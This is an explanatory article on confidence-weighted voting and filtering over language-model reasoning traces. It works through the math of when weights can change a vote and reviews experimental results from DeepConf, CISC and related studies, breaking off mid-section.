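# Why confidence-weighted voting adds little when reasoning models are confidently wrong

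## How does confidence-weighted voting work, and what does it assume?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is drawn at random according to those probabilities. A model given the same problem twice will therefore usually write two different texts. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The full text of one attempt, ending in a final answer, is called a reasoning trace. On hard competition mathematics, a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

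Different traces for the same problem often end in different answers. The standard way to choose among them is majority voting, which samples several traces and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method under the name self-consistency. With PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, voting among 40 sampled traces raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single trace in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

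Voting should help if correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree on their final answers more than incorrect ones do. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that they do, because a problem may allow many routes to its one right answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. Suppose that four of ten traces end in the correct answer, 18, and the other six end in six different numbers. Then 18 wins with four votes, although most of the traces were wrong. If the six wrong traces had all ended in 26, the vote would have returned 26.

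Majority voting gives each trace one vote, whether its reasoning is careful or muddled, and it can need a great many traces. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that majority voting raises the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but uses 511 additional traces per problem. The paper introduced DeepConf, a form of confidence-weighted voting, in August 2025. Like other such methods, DeepConf is meant to get more out of the same traces by giving some more weight than others.

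### Scoring a token

The weights come from the probabilities that the model computed while it was writing. Fu and colleagues define the token confidence at one position as the negative mean log-probability of the k most probable candidates for that position:

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

With k = 3 and natural logarithms, the score is 3.08 if the top three candidates have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.11 if they have 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. When one candidate takes nearly all the probability, the score is high because the other candidates have log-probabilities far below zero. The probable candidate itself adds almost nothing, since its log-probability is near zero. The score is lowest when the k candidates share all the probability equally, where it equals log k, or 1.10 for three candidates. In practice k is larger. The ICLR conference version of *Deep Think with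 Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the top 20 candidates, and its traces average somewhere between 14 and 22 on problems from another competition, HMMT.

The formula does not depend on which token the sampler draws. If it draws one of the candidates with probability 0.01, the position still scores 3.08. More importantly, the score measures the model's certainty about the next token, not whether the answer is correct. Once the model has written the first half of "hypotenuse", the second half is almost certain, whether or not the proof is sound. Any link between token confidence and correctness is empirical and may hold for one model but not another.

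### Scoring a trace

A vote needs one number per trace. The simplest choice is the average of the token confidences over the whole trace. It is a close relative of self-certainty, an earlier measure from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. At each position they measure how far the model's distribution p lies from the uniform distribution, which spreads its probability evenly over all V tokens in the vocabulary, and they then average over the n positions of the trace:

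self-certainty = −(1/nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. If we take V out of the logarithm, self-certainty equals the average token confidence with k set to the whole vocabulary, apart from a constant, log V. In the small case above, with a vocabulary of three tokens, self-certainty would be 1.98 for the peaked distribution and 0.01 for the flat one. Fu and colleagues also call their own average "self-certainty", though it covers 20 candidates rather than the full vocabulary.

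Kang and colleagues chose self-certainty after comparing it with several other measures, including entropy and perplexity. Unlike self-certainty, perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the sampled tokens. They sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fairly hard problems from MATH. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity did not clearly separate the two groups, and it favoured responses that contained no answer.

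They also explain why average confidence over a long text should fall when the text contains a mistake. An early error, they argue, lowers confidence in the steps that follow as well as in the step where it occurs. Their example is a quadratic equation solved twice. One solution factors the equation wrongly in its first step and then calculates correctly, yet its later steps score lower than those of the correct solution. This is only one pair of samples, chosen to illustrate the claim, but the whole approach depends on mistakes making the later distributions less certain.

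An average can also bury a local breakdown. Fu and colleagues point to passages where confidence drops sharply amid repeated tokens such as "wait" and "think again", and which a few thousand confident tokens elsewhere can mask. They therefore compute confidence over sliding windows of, say, 2,048 tokens, and derive three further scores:

- **Lowest window:** the confidence of the least confident window in the trace.
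- **Lowest 10% of windows:** the mean over the least confident tenth of the windows, which is less at the mercy of a single bad stretch.
- **Tail:** the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, on the grounds that long traces often deteriorate towards the end and that the concluding steps fix the answer.

These scores can rank the same two traces differently. For example, if two traces are each split into four equal blocks, with block confidences of 18, 18, 10 and 18 in the first and 15 throughout the second, the first has the higher average (16 to 15) and the higher tail (18 to 15), but the second has the higher lowest block (15 to 10). Which ranking is right depends on whether the dip to 10 was a mistake or useful checking, and the confidence value doesn't distinguish the two. Confidence at the start of a trace seems to matter least. In the DeepConf experiments, confidence over the first tenth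 of the tokens was only weakly related to correctness, presumably because those tokens mostly restate the problem and plan.

### Weighting and filtering the vote

With a score for every trace, the rule in DeepConf is short:

1. Sample N traces for the problem and extract the final answer of each.
2. Compute the chosen trace confidence for each trace.
3. Rank the traces by confidence and keep only the top share, either 10% or 90%. This is confidence filtering.
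4. For each distinct answer, add up the confidences of the remaining traces that end in it.
5. Return the answer with the largest total.

Without step 3, the procedure is plain confidence-weighted voting, and with equal weights it would be majority voting. Suppose five traces have confidences of 17, 15, 13, 11 and 9 and give the answers 109, 103, 109, 104 and 98. The answer 109 wins with 17 + 13 = 30, twice the total for 103. These numbers come from a diagram in the paper, but the diagram gives 109 the average of its two confidences, 15, while the written formula uses the sum. The difference matters because an average ignores how many traces gave an answer. Wang and colleagues tried averaging with similar probability weights in 2022, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 22.1%.

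Filtering is much cruder than weighting. Out of 512 traces, the 10% setting discards about 460 before the vote, and Fu and colleagues warn that the few left can all be wrong together if the model has a bias. The 90% setting removes only the least confident tenth. The stricter filter largely accounts for their reported gains over majority voting, and it also produces the losses.

DeepConf can also filter while the model is still writing. The lowest-window score cannot rise as a trace gets longer, so once a trace drops below the cut-off, the system can stop generating it. The cut-off comes from 16 complete traces that the model writes first for the same problem. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the total weight or the budget runs out. This saves computation, but it relies on the same assumption about confidence as the ordinary filter.

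Kang and colleagues weight votes by confidence rank instead of raw score, because adding up raw scores makes the outcome depend on their scale, and a few samples may have spuriously high confidence. With N traces, the trace ranked r receives (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes. Setting p to zero gives majority voting, while a very large p effectively selects the most confident trace's answer. On mathematics problems with clear final answers, picking the most confident trace did worse than majority voting over the same number of samples.

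*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) introduced Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), an early method in the current generation of confidence-weighted voting. CISC divides each trace's confidence score by a temperature, exponentiates the result, and scales the weights for each problem to sum to one. A high temperature brings the vote closer to a plain majority vote, while a low one gives nearly all the weight to the most confident trace. The temperature needs tuning for each model and each kind of confidence score, on questions with known answers.

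### Other places to find confidence

Besides using token probabilities, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, for instance from 0 to 100, after it has written its answer. One can also ask it whether the answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "True", a score known as P(True). Taubenfeld and colleagues implement this as the probability of the token "1" when the model must reply with 0 or 1. Both methods require a further prompt after each trace, but it is only about 20 tokens long and the reply is a single token. Agreement among samples is also a popular signal, but majority voting already counts it, so it can hardly serve as an independent correction to the vote. CISC also works with the length-normalised probability of the response, the weight that Wang and colleagues had tried first.

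### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score sounds like one that matches reality. The usual test is calibration: over many questions, answers given with 70% confidence should turn out right about 70% of the time. Voting needs something else, because a vote only ever compares traces for the same problem. Taubenfeld and colleagues make the difference plain with an imaginary model and two kinds of question:

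- Easy questions: the model is right 95% of the time, and every answer has confidence 0.95.
- Hard questions: the model is right 5% of the time, and every answer has confidence 0.05.

The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for voting, because it gives all traces for a given question equal weight. It lacks within-question discrimination, the ability to rank correct traces above incorrect ones for the same question.

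A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. In the example, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the AUROC is 0.95 across all the answers but 0.5 within any single question. A high AUROC over a whole benchmark may therefore show only that the score separates easy questions from hard ones.

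To measure the within-question kind, Taubenfeld and colleagues formed every pair of one correct and one incorrect response from 30 responses per question, and counted how often the correct one had the higher confidence. The averages below cover nine instruction-tuned models and four benchmarks. The last column gives the reduction in samples from using a weighted vote over ten responses instead of a larger majority vote with the same accuracy.

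| Confidence score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Correct response ranked higher | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful in the vote, and the third and fourth columns rank the methods in the same order. Four methods are limited evidence for a general rule, and the calibration ranking depends somewhat on the measure. By the Brier score, another standard test of probability forecasts, the 0-to-100 statement comes first and the binary one third. The logical point does not depend on these data. Even the best method ranked the correct response higher in fewer than two-thirds of the pairs. The models were ordinary instruction-tuned ones whose responses typically ran to hundreds of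 tokens, so the percentages may not hold for models that reason for tens of thousands.

### The assumption

If correct traces carried more weight, the gain could be large. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, while a vote that counts correct traces double needs fewer than ten. The calculation assumes that the correct traces are the ones that receive the higher weight.

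In the first attempt at confidence weighting, Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM-540B trace by its length-normalised probability. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% with equal votes. The probabilities were too close together for the weighting to help, and they inferred that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and incorrect solutions. Taubenfeld and colleagues reply that closely bunched scores can still contain a usable signal once they are rescaled. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) again found equal weights the most robust choice for combining traces, although their main comparison used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

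Unlike PaLM, many of today's reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems with known answers and training reinforces the traces whose final answer passes an automatic check. The reward depends only on that answer, so a wrong trace written with complete certainty gets the same reward as a wrong trace full of hesitation.

Fu and colleagues name high confidence on incorrect reasoning as a key limitation in their experiments. Weighting and filtering can both work despite some confident errors, as long as these are the exception. But both methods require that, among traces for the same problem, the wrong ones tend to be less confident than the right ones.

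## When can confidence weights change the result of a vote?

In a confidence-weighted vote, an answer's total is the number of traces that end in it times their mean confidence. If more traces end in a wrong answer than in the correct one, the correct answer can win only if its traces' mean confidence is high enough to offset their smaller number.

### The large-sample condition

Suppose that the traces for a problem are independent draws from one model. As their number grows, the share ending in answer a approaches P(a), the probability that the model gives that answer. The mean confidence of those traces approaches E[C | a], the expected confidence of a trace that ends in a. The weighted vote therefore settles on the answer with the largest value of

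P(a) × E[C | a]

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Inference Scaling Laws* for weights from a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions. They also show that expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast, so beyond some point extra samples only make the same result more certain. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) use the same product in *CITE* as the target of confidence-weighted voting and devise a test for when sampling can stop. Passing the test means that an answer is very probably the one the vote would settle on. They distinguish this from the answer being correct.

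With equal weights, the vote depends only on P(a), the probability that a trace gives answer a. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that majority voting fails approaches 100% as traces are added. For example, if a problem has two possible answers and each trace is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 traces is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 traces about 2%.

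Confidence weights are supposed to rescue problems like this one. Let r be the correct answer and w its strongest wrong rival. The correct answer wins if

E[C | r] / E[C | w] > P(w) / P(r)

For a correct minority to win a confidence-weighted vote, the ratio of its mean confidence to the majority's must exceed the ratio of the majority's votes to its own. In an invented example, 36 of 64 traces end in the same wrong answer and the other 28 in the correct one. The ratio of votes is 36/28, or 1.29, so the correct traces must be at least 29% more confident on average. If the wrong traces have a mean confidence of 16.0 and the correct ones 16.8, the ratio is 1.05, and the wrong answer wins with a total confidence of 576 to 470. The correct traces would need a mean of about 20.6 to win.

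With two answers and a confidence ratio of R in favour of the correct one, weighting corrects the result only if the share of correct traces lies between 1/(1 + R) and one half. For a ratio of 1.05, that is between 48.8% and 50%. In a vote of 64 traces, such weights can break a tie but cannot overcome even a lead of 33 to 31. In a vote of 512, they can overcome a lead of at most 12. If correct traces counted double, as in the calculation by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the lower limit would fall to 33.3%. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proves a result of the same form for weights based on how often an answer recurs when the model regenerates its reasoning from a prefix. These weights also recover a correct minority only if single-trace accuracy falls within a certain interval.

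The condition is therefore stricter than a remark by Wu and colleagues suggests. They say informally that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than majority voting as long as correct solutions score higher on average. In the example with 64 traces, correct solutions do score higher, but weighting doesn't change the result. Weighting can even lose a problem that majority voting gets right, because the correct answer's total score has to beat the total for each wrong answer. Suppose 40 of 100 traces give the correct answer with a mean score of 16, 35 give one wrong answer with a mean of 19, and 25 give another with a mean of 10. The wrong traces average 15.25, less than the correct ones, yet the first wrong answer beats the correct one by 665 to 640.

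### Offset and scale

Multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number and leaves the winner unchanged. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes this for weighted majority rules in general. Subtracting the same number from every score is different, because an answer with more traces loses more. In the example with 36 wrong and 28 correct traces, it can reverse the result:

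| Change to every score | Total for the wrong answer | Total for the correct answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 576 | 470 | Wrong |
| Multiply by 10 | 5,760 | 4,704 | Wrong |
| Subtract 10 | 216 | 190 | Wrong |
| Subtract 15 | 36 | 50 | Correct |

All four rows have the same traces, ranked in the same order by confidence. Subtracting any amount above 13.2 makes the correct answer win the vote, because it removes most of the confidence the two groups share and leaves the 0.8 difference between them.

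The effect of confidence weights depends on the gap between the scores of correct and wrong traces relative to their common level, so high confidence does no harm by itself. If training doubled every score, the vote would not change. If it instead added 16 to every score, the correct traces' advantage would shrink from 5% to 2.5%, although the gap would still be 0.8. Token confidence has a high minimum of log k, or 3.0 with 20 candidates.

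However, subtraction doesn't reliably help, because it magnifies the relative gap in confidence whether the more confident traces are right or wrong. If the 36 traces were correct and the 28 more confident traces were wrong, the right answer would win by 576 to 470 on raw scores, but the wrong answer would win by 50 to 36 after subtracting 15 from each score. When all the scores share a high baseline, the weighted vote stays close to a majority vote, which limits both the damage from misleading scores and the benefit from good ones. Subtraction also gives the least confident traces negative weights, so they count against their own answers.

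These changes have the opposite effects on CISC. Because its weights are exponential and normalised, adding a constant to every score has no effect, but multiplying every score by a constant does. If every trace in the example had its group's mean confidence, the correct answer would win at any temperature below about 3.2. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that normalising the scores in this way raised the average saving in samples from 32% to 46% for P(True), from 24% to 31% for response probability and from 20% to 30% for stated confidence. Kang and colleagues use rank weights, which depend only on the order of the traces, so neither change affects them.

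Another approach is to weaken the count. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, score each answer as

(number of traces)^α × (mean trace score)

With α = 1 and confidence as the trace score, this is the weighted vote in DeepConf. They argue that raw counts can overwhelm small differences in confidence, so they set α to 0.5. That lowers the ratio required in the example from 1.29 to 1.13, which is still more than 1.05. On its own, the change also did little in their experiments. Across four models and four mathematics competitions, accuracy averaged 70.0% with the change and 69.8% with ordinary weighting by mean confidence.

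Wang, Liu and colleagues got further by changing the trace score. To each trace's mean confidence they add a multiple, β, of the rise in confidence from its first tenth to its last. Their guideline, estimated on a few questions with known answers, is to set β so that the added term differs between right and wrong traces by an average of 0.5 to 1.5 times the mean confidence. A gap of that size can overturn a substantial majority. With both changes, average accuracy was 74.6%. It fell to 70.2% when they added the final confidence without subtracting the initial confidence. They take this as evidence that the change in confidence over a trace is informative in itself. But leaving out the subtraction also brings back the high level of confidence common to all traces, multiplied by β, which alone would weaken the score, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

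### What filtering does

Confidence filtering uses only the order of the scores, so it is also unaffected by adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive constant. Its effect depends on how large the gap is relative to the spread of scores among traces for the same problem. A gap that is small compared with the overall level of the scores may be large compared with that spread, and filtering can then help even when weighting doesn't.

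Suppose that 40% of the traces are correct, that confidence is normally distributed among both correct and wrong traces with the same variance, and that the correct traces are half a standard deviation higher on average. That gives an AUROC of about 0.64. To keep the top 10%, the filter needs a cut-off about 1.52 standard deviations above the mean of the wrong traces. About 15.4% of the correct traces pass it, but only 6.4% of the wrong ones. The correct share among the traces that remain is therefore

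(0.40 × 0.154) / (0.40 × 0.154 + 0.60 × 0.064) ≈ 0.61

A 40% minority has become a 61% majority. The same calculation gives the other cases, always with a gap of half a standard deviation or none:

| Correct share before filtering | More confident traces | Correct share in top 90% | Correct share in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Correct | 42% | 61% |
| 40% | Neither | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | Wrong | 38% | 21% |
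| 60% | Correct | 62% | 79% |
| 60% | Neither | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | Wrong | 58% | 39% |

The 10% filter hurts as much when the wrong traces are more confident as it helps when the correct ones are, and it can turn a 60% correct majority into a 39% minority. The 90% filter hardly changes the shares in any row. This fits Fu and colleagues' advice to use it as the safer option when a model is overconfident on problems it gets wrong, though it is safer largely because it changes the shares so little.

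These shares are for a very large number of traces. DeepConf usually samples 512, and the stricter filter keeps 51 of them. If 61% of the kept traces are correct on average and all the wrong ones agree, the correct answer has a majority about 95% of the time. If DeepConf samples only 64 traces, the filter keeps six. The correct answer then has an outright majority a little under 60% of the time, and the vote is tied more than a quarter of the time.

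### Which problems weights can affect

For any set of samples, every problem in a benchmark falls into one of three groups:

- **Correct majority:** the correct answer has the most votes, even if it has fewer than half. Majority voting already solves the problem, so weights can only lose it.
- **Correct minority:** at least one trace is correct, but some wrong answer has more votes. Weights can gain only here.
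- **No correct trace:** every sampled answer is wrong, and no choice of weights can help.

The first two groups together make up the oracle accuracy, the share of problems on which at least one sampled trace is correct. No method that selects among the samples can exceed it. Weights can improve on majority voting by at most the share of correct-minority problems, and only if they make the correct answer win on all of those problems without overturning any correct majority.

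In a hypothetical competition of 30 problems, the correct answer has a majority of the traces on 24 problems, a minority on two and none on four. Majority voting scores 80%. The oracle ceiling, which is the score from picking the correct answer whenever any trace reaches it, is 86.7%. A weighting scheme that corrects one of the two minority problems gains 3.3 points, but overturning one of the 24 correct majorities cancels the gain. The better the model does under majority voting, the more correct results weighting can overturn and the fewer wrong ones it can correct.

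Sampling more traces raises oracle accuracy, the share of problems with at least one correct trace, but it doesn't necessarily make confidence weights more likely to change the vote. If a model finds the correct answer in 1% of its traces, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 15% with 16 traces and over 99% with 512. But if half of the traces agree on one wrong answer, the correct traces would still need 50 times the mean confidence of those wrong traces to win.

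*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) examines such gains and losses in a scheme that weights reasoning steps by how many traces state them. Few traces argue for a minority answer, so its steps usually score low, and the scheme rarely overturns a clear majority. When it does change a result, whether the change helps depends on which side's traces have more steps in common. Where the scheme corrected a voting error, the overlap among correct traces was 8.4 percentage points higher than among traces for the leading wrong answer. Where it broke a correct vote, the overlap among correct traces was 6.4 points lower. On questions where the scheme and majority voting were both right or both wrong, the difference averaged only 0.8 points. These weights measure agreement between steps instead of token confidence, but the pattern matches the prediction from the condition on means. Finding the sign of the gap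 for a new problem requires knowing which answer is correct.

### The best weights when reliability is known

Decision theory has an exact answer to the question of how much each vote should count, under conditions that Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out. Several voters choose between two answers, each equally likely to be right beforehand. They err independently, and voter i is right with a known probability pᵢ. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the rule with the fewest errors gives each voter the weight

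wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

This weight is the log-odds that the voter is right. A vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), and taking logarithms turns the product over voters into a sum. A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, so one 90% voter outvotes two 70% voters but not three. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right less often has a negative weight.

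Log-odds thus have a meaningful zero, which raw token confidence lacks. If the confidence scores of right and wrong traces are normally distributed with equal variance, as in the filtering calculation, the log-odds that a trace is correct rise linearly with its confidence. If the mean is 16.0 for wrong traces and 16.8 for right ones, and the model is right half the time, the log-odds are zero at a confidence of 16.4. Each problem therefore has a correct offset to subtract from confidence, but calculating it requires the mean confidence of the right and wrong traces and the model's accuracy on that problem, none of which is known at the time of the vote.

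Repeated samples from one model can meet some of the other conditions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that if the prompt and settings stay fixed, samples for the same question are independent and each has the same probability of being correct. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that voters with the same probability of being correct should have equal weights, and takes this to justify majority voting with a single model.

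That proof is based only on the answers, so it does not establish whether a confidence score could tell the more reliable traces from the less reliable ones. It also assumes that the model does better than chance on the problem. If the model is right on fewer than half of its samples in a two-way choice, the log-odds weights are all equal but negative, and the best rule is to return the answer with fewer votes.

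The two-way choice and the known reliability are the conditions that fail. Most competition problems have far more than two possible answers. Each trace votes only once, so there is no record from which to estimate its reliability, and the model's accuracy on other problems is a poor substitute. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-way problems and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average accuracy of 60%. Its samples are not independent over the whole set, because 40% of all traces are wrong, but after one wrong trace the next one for the same problem is wrong 62.5% of the time. Independent voters who were each right 60% of the time on every problem would approach perfect accuracy as their number grew. The accuracy of this model's majority vote approaches 50%, because the vote settles on the wrong answer for every problem in the harder half.

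The votes alone don't show whether the model is usually right or usually wrong on a problem. Sasahara and colleagues note that in a two-way choice, the samples are equally likely to split whether the model is right with probability p or 1 − p. We would expect a 60 to 40 split from a model that is right 60% of the time, but also from one that is right 40% of the time. Confidence would have to distinguish these two cases.

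## How much has confidence weighting gained in experiments?

In experiments with reasoning models, confidence weighting has hardly changed accuracy. Confidence filtering has changed it much more, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. The DeepConf experiments show this difference most directly, because Fu and colleagues report results both for votes with weights alone and for votes with the filter.

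They generated 4,096 complete traces for each problem. In each of 64 runs, they drew 512 of these at random and held a vote, then averaged the accuracy across runs. They tested five open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and DeepSeek-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained on output from its much larger R1 model. Four of the benchmarks are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025). The fifth, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and they tested only the DeepSeek and Qwen models on it, for a total of 23 combinations of model and benchmark.

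### Weighting and filtering in DeepConf

The main results cover 14 of these combinations. Weighting all 512 traces by average confidence changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.4 points, and in seven cases accuracy was the same to one decimal place. In the other nine combinations, the largest drop was 0.2 points and no gain exceeded 0.4. Across all 23, majority voting and the weighted vote both average 83.0%. The largest gain, 0.4 points for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, is about one extra problem solved in every eight runs.

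Other confidence scores did little better as weights. Without a filter, weighting votes by confidence in the lowest window, the lowest 10% of windows or the tail gave average accuracies between 83.0% and 83.2%. The largest single gain was 1.5 points, for GPT-OSS-120B on BRUMO with tail confidence.

Filtering had much larger effects. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on the same problems. The table below, calculated from their results, gives changes from majority voting in percentage points. Weighting uses average confidence and the filter uses tail confidence.

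| Model | Majority vote, average | Weighting alone, range | Top 10%, average | Top 10%, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 80.9% | 0.0 to +0.3 | +5.5 | +0.1 to +14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 0.0 to +0.1 | +1.2 | −6.9 to +6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8% | −0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 | −2.1 to +4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3% | −0.2 to +0.1 | −1.0 | −2.7 to +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 0.0 to +0.1 | +0.6 | −4.0 to +2.9 |

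The filter gained an average of 1.5 points over all 23 combinations, but DeepSeek-8B accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain. The average gain for the other four models is under 0.4 points. On the four competitions, those four models together solved only about one more problem in 480 attempts with the filter than without it.

On HMMT, GPT-OSS-120B did worse than majority voting with all nine scores that Fu and colleagues used for the 10% filter. Its accuracy ranged from 92.6%, with the lowest 512-token window, down to 80.3% with average confidence, a loss of nearly four problems out of 30. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to rare problems on which the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. Even one such problem matters, because each is worth 3.3 points. With the lowest-window score, the 10% filter reduced accuracy in eight of 20 combinations.

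Stricter filtering tends to make the filter's effect larger, whether it helps or hurts. The next table shows this for three combinations, again with the lowest-window score. Each figure is the best accuracy at any number of traces up to 512, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

| Traces kept | DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | Qwen3-32B, HMMT | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equal votes | 69.6% | 63.4% | 82.6% |
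| Top 90% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Top 75% | 70.3% | 64.5% | 81.8% |
| Top 50% | 73.4% | 66.7% | 79.5% |
| Top 25% | 75.4% | 67.3% | 79.4% |
| Top 10% | 79.0% | 64.4% | 77.9% |

On AIME 2025, majority voting gives DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-8B almost the same accuracy, 82.3% and 82.6%. Keeping only the top 10% of traces by tail confidence raises DeepSeek-8B to 87.4% but lowers Qwen3-8B to 75.7%. The two models have the same architecture and size, so the difference probably comes from their training. The sampling settings may also contribute, since DeepSeek-8B could write up to 64,000 tokens per trace and Qwen3-8B only 32,000.

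### How far 30 problems can be trusted

Repeating the draw 64 times averages out chance variation in which traces are drawn, but not in which problems are tested, because every run uses the same 30. DeepSeek-8B's 14.3-point gain on HMMT is a net improvement of about four problems. If the filter had changed the outcome on exactly four problems, all for the better, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125.

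The evidence for DeepSeek-8B is stronger when all four competitions are combined. Its net gain is then about eight problems out of 120, which would be hard to explain by chance unless many losses offset even more gains. The other models mostly gained or lost one or two problems per competition. These results show that the filter can help or harm, but not much about how often it would do either on new problems.

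DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 97.0% for majority voting, a difference of slightly less than one problem. A single trace from this model scores 91.8%, so majority voting accounts for 5.2 of the 8.1 points that DeepConf gains over a single trace. The 99.9% also depends on picking the best of several confidence measures for filtering traces. Keeping the top 10% of traces by the other measures gives between 97.4% and 99.4%. Choosing the measure after seeing the results makes the filter look more reliable than it would be for someone who had to choose beforehand.

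### Althoubi's 280 comparisons

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested weighting on many more problems, with far fewer traces for each. The eight models tested use only six sets of weights, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each ran with thinking mode on and off. A setting in the prompt template controls this mode, so the two runs compare reasoning with ordinary answering using the same parameters. The other models were two reasoning models, Olmo-3-Think-7B and Olmo-3-Think-32B, and two without reasoning training, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B.

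Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 responses. The problems came from five benchmarks:

- MATH-500, with 500 mathematics problems
- AIME, with 90 problems
- AMC, an easier competition, with 83 problems
- GPQA-Diamond, with 198 four-option science questions
- MMLU-Pro, with 300 ten-option questions from many subjects

Althoubi computed twelve confidence signals in six families: probes of whether an answer is right, token entropy, log-probability, trace length, agreement with the other samples, and hedging words such as "maybe". Six methods each weighted votes by one signal from a different family, and a seventh combined those six signals in a formula fitted on MATH-500. The signals did not include the scores used in DeepConf. Testing the seven methods with eight models on five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with majority voting.

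None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study runs many tests. Without the correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance alone.

This null result is weaker evidence than one would expect from 280 comparisons. A comparison can yield a low p-value only if the two votes differ on enough problems, and here they differed on an average of 3.6 problems. To pass the corrected threshold, a method would have had to change the outcome on at least 13 problems and improve every one of them, so most of the comparisons had little chance of detecting a gain. Althoubi makes a similar point about the tests and relies more on how often the votes differ.

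The confidence-weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of 65,576 problem-method pairs. Even if it had been right in all 1,010 remaining cases, accuracy would have risen by only 1.5 points. The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those cases. If the plain vote was right in all the others, the net gain is about 0.2 points. By comparison, going from one sample to a plain vote over eight gained the reasoning models an average of 2.7 points.

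The 56.3% rate is above one half, so the weights may contain a little information about which answer is right. The difference would be significant under a simple binomial test on the 1,010 cases, but those cases are not independent, because the same problem can appear under several methods and models. The rate also fell from 58.9% to 56.3% as Althoubi added models to the study.

Weighting by the agreement signal raises the overall rate of agreement with the plain vote, because it can only reinforce the answer that already leads. If we exclude that method and assume it never changed a result, the other six still agreed with the plain vote about 98.2% of the time.

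Majority voting also left errors for confidence weighting to correct. Each reasoning model had between 47 and 107 problems, or 4% to 9% of the 1,171, on which at least one sample was correct but fewer than half were. Majority voting already solved about a tenth of these because the wrong samples were split among different answers. On the rest, better weights could in principle have made the correct answer win.

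Combining the signals didn't help either. Althoubi compared the AUROC of the fitted formula with that of agreement alone. The formula scored 0.012 higher over all five benchmarks, but the average difference was −0.0003 on the four not used for fitting. Its gain on MATH-500, the benchmark used for fitting, did not carry over to the others. One of its inputs, the log-probability of the final answer, was even negatively associated with correctness for Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

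### Savings in samples and tokens

The best results for confidence weighting come from CISC, and they are mostly reductions in the number of samples needed. Taubenfeld and colleagues report a 46% reduction with P(True), meaning that a weighted vote over ten responses did as well as a plain vote over 18 or 19.

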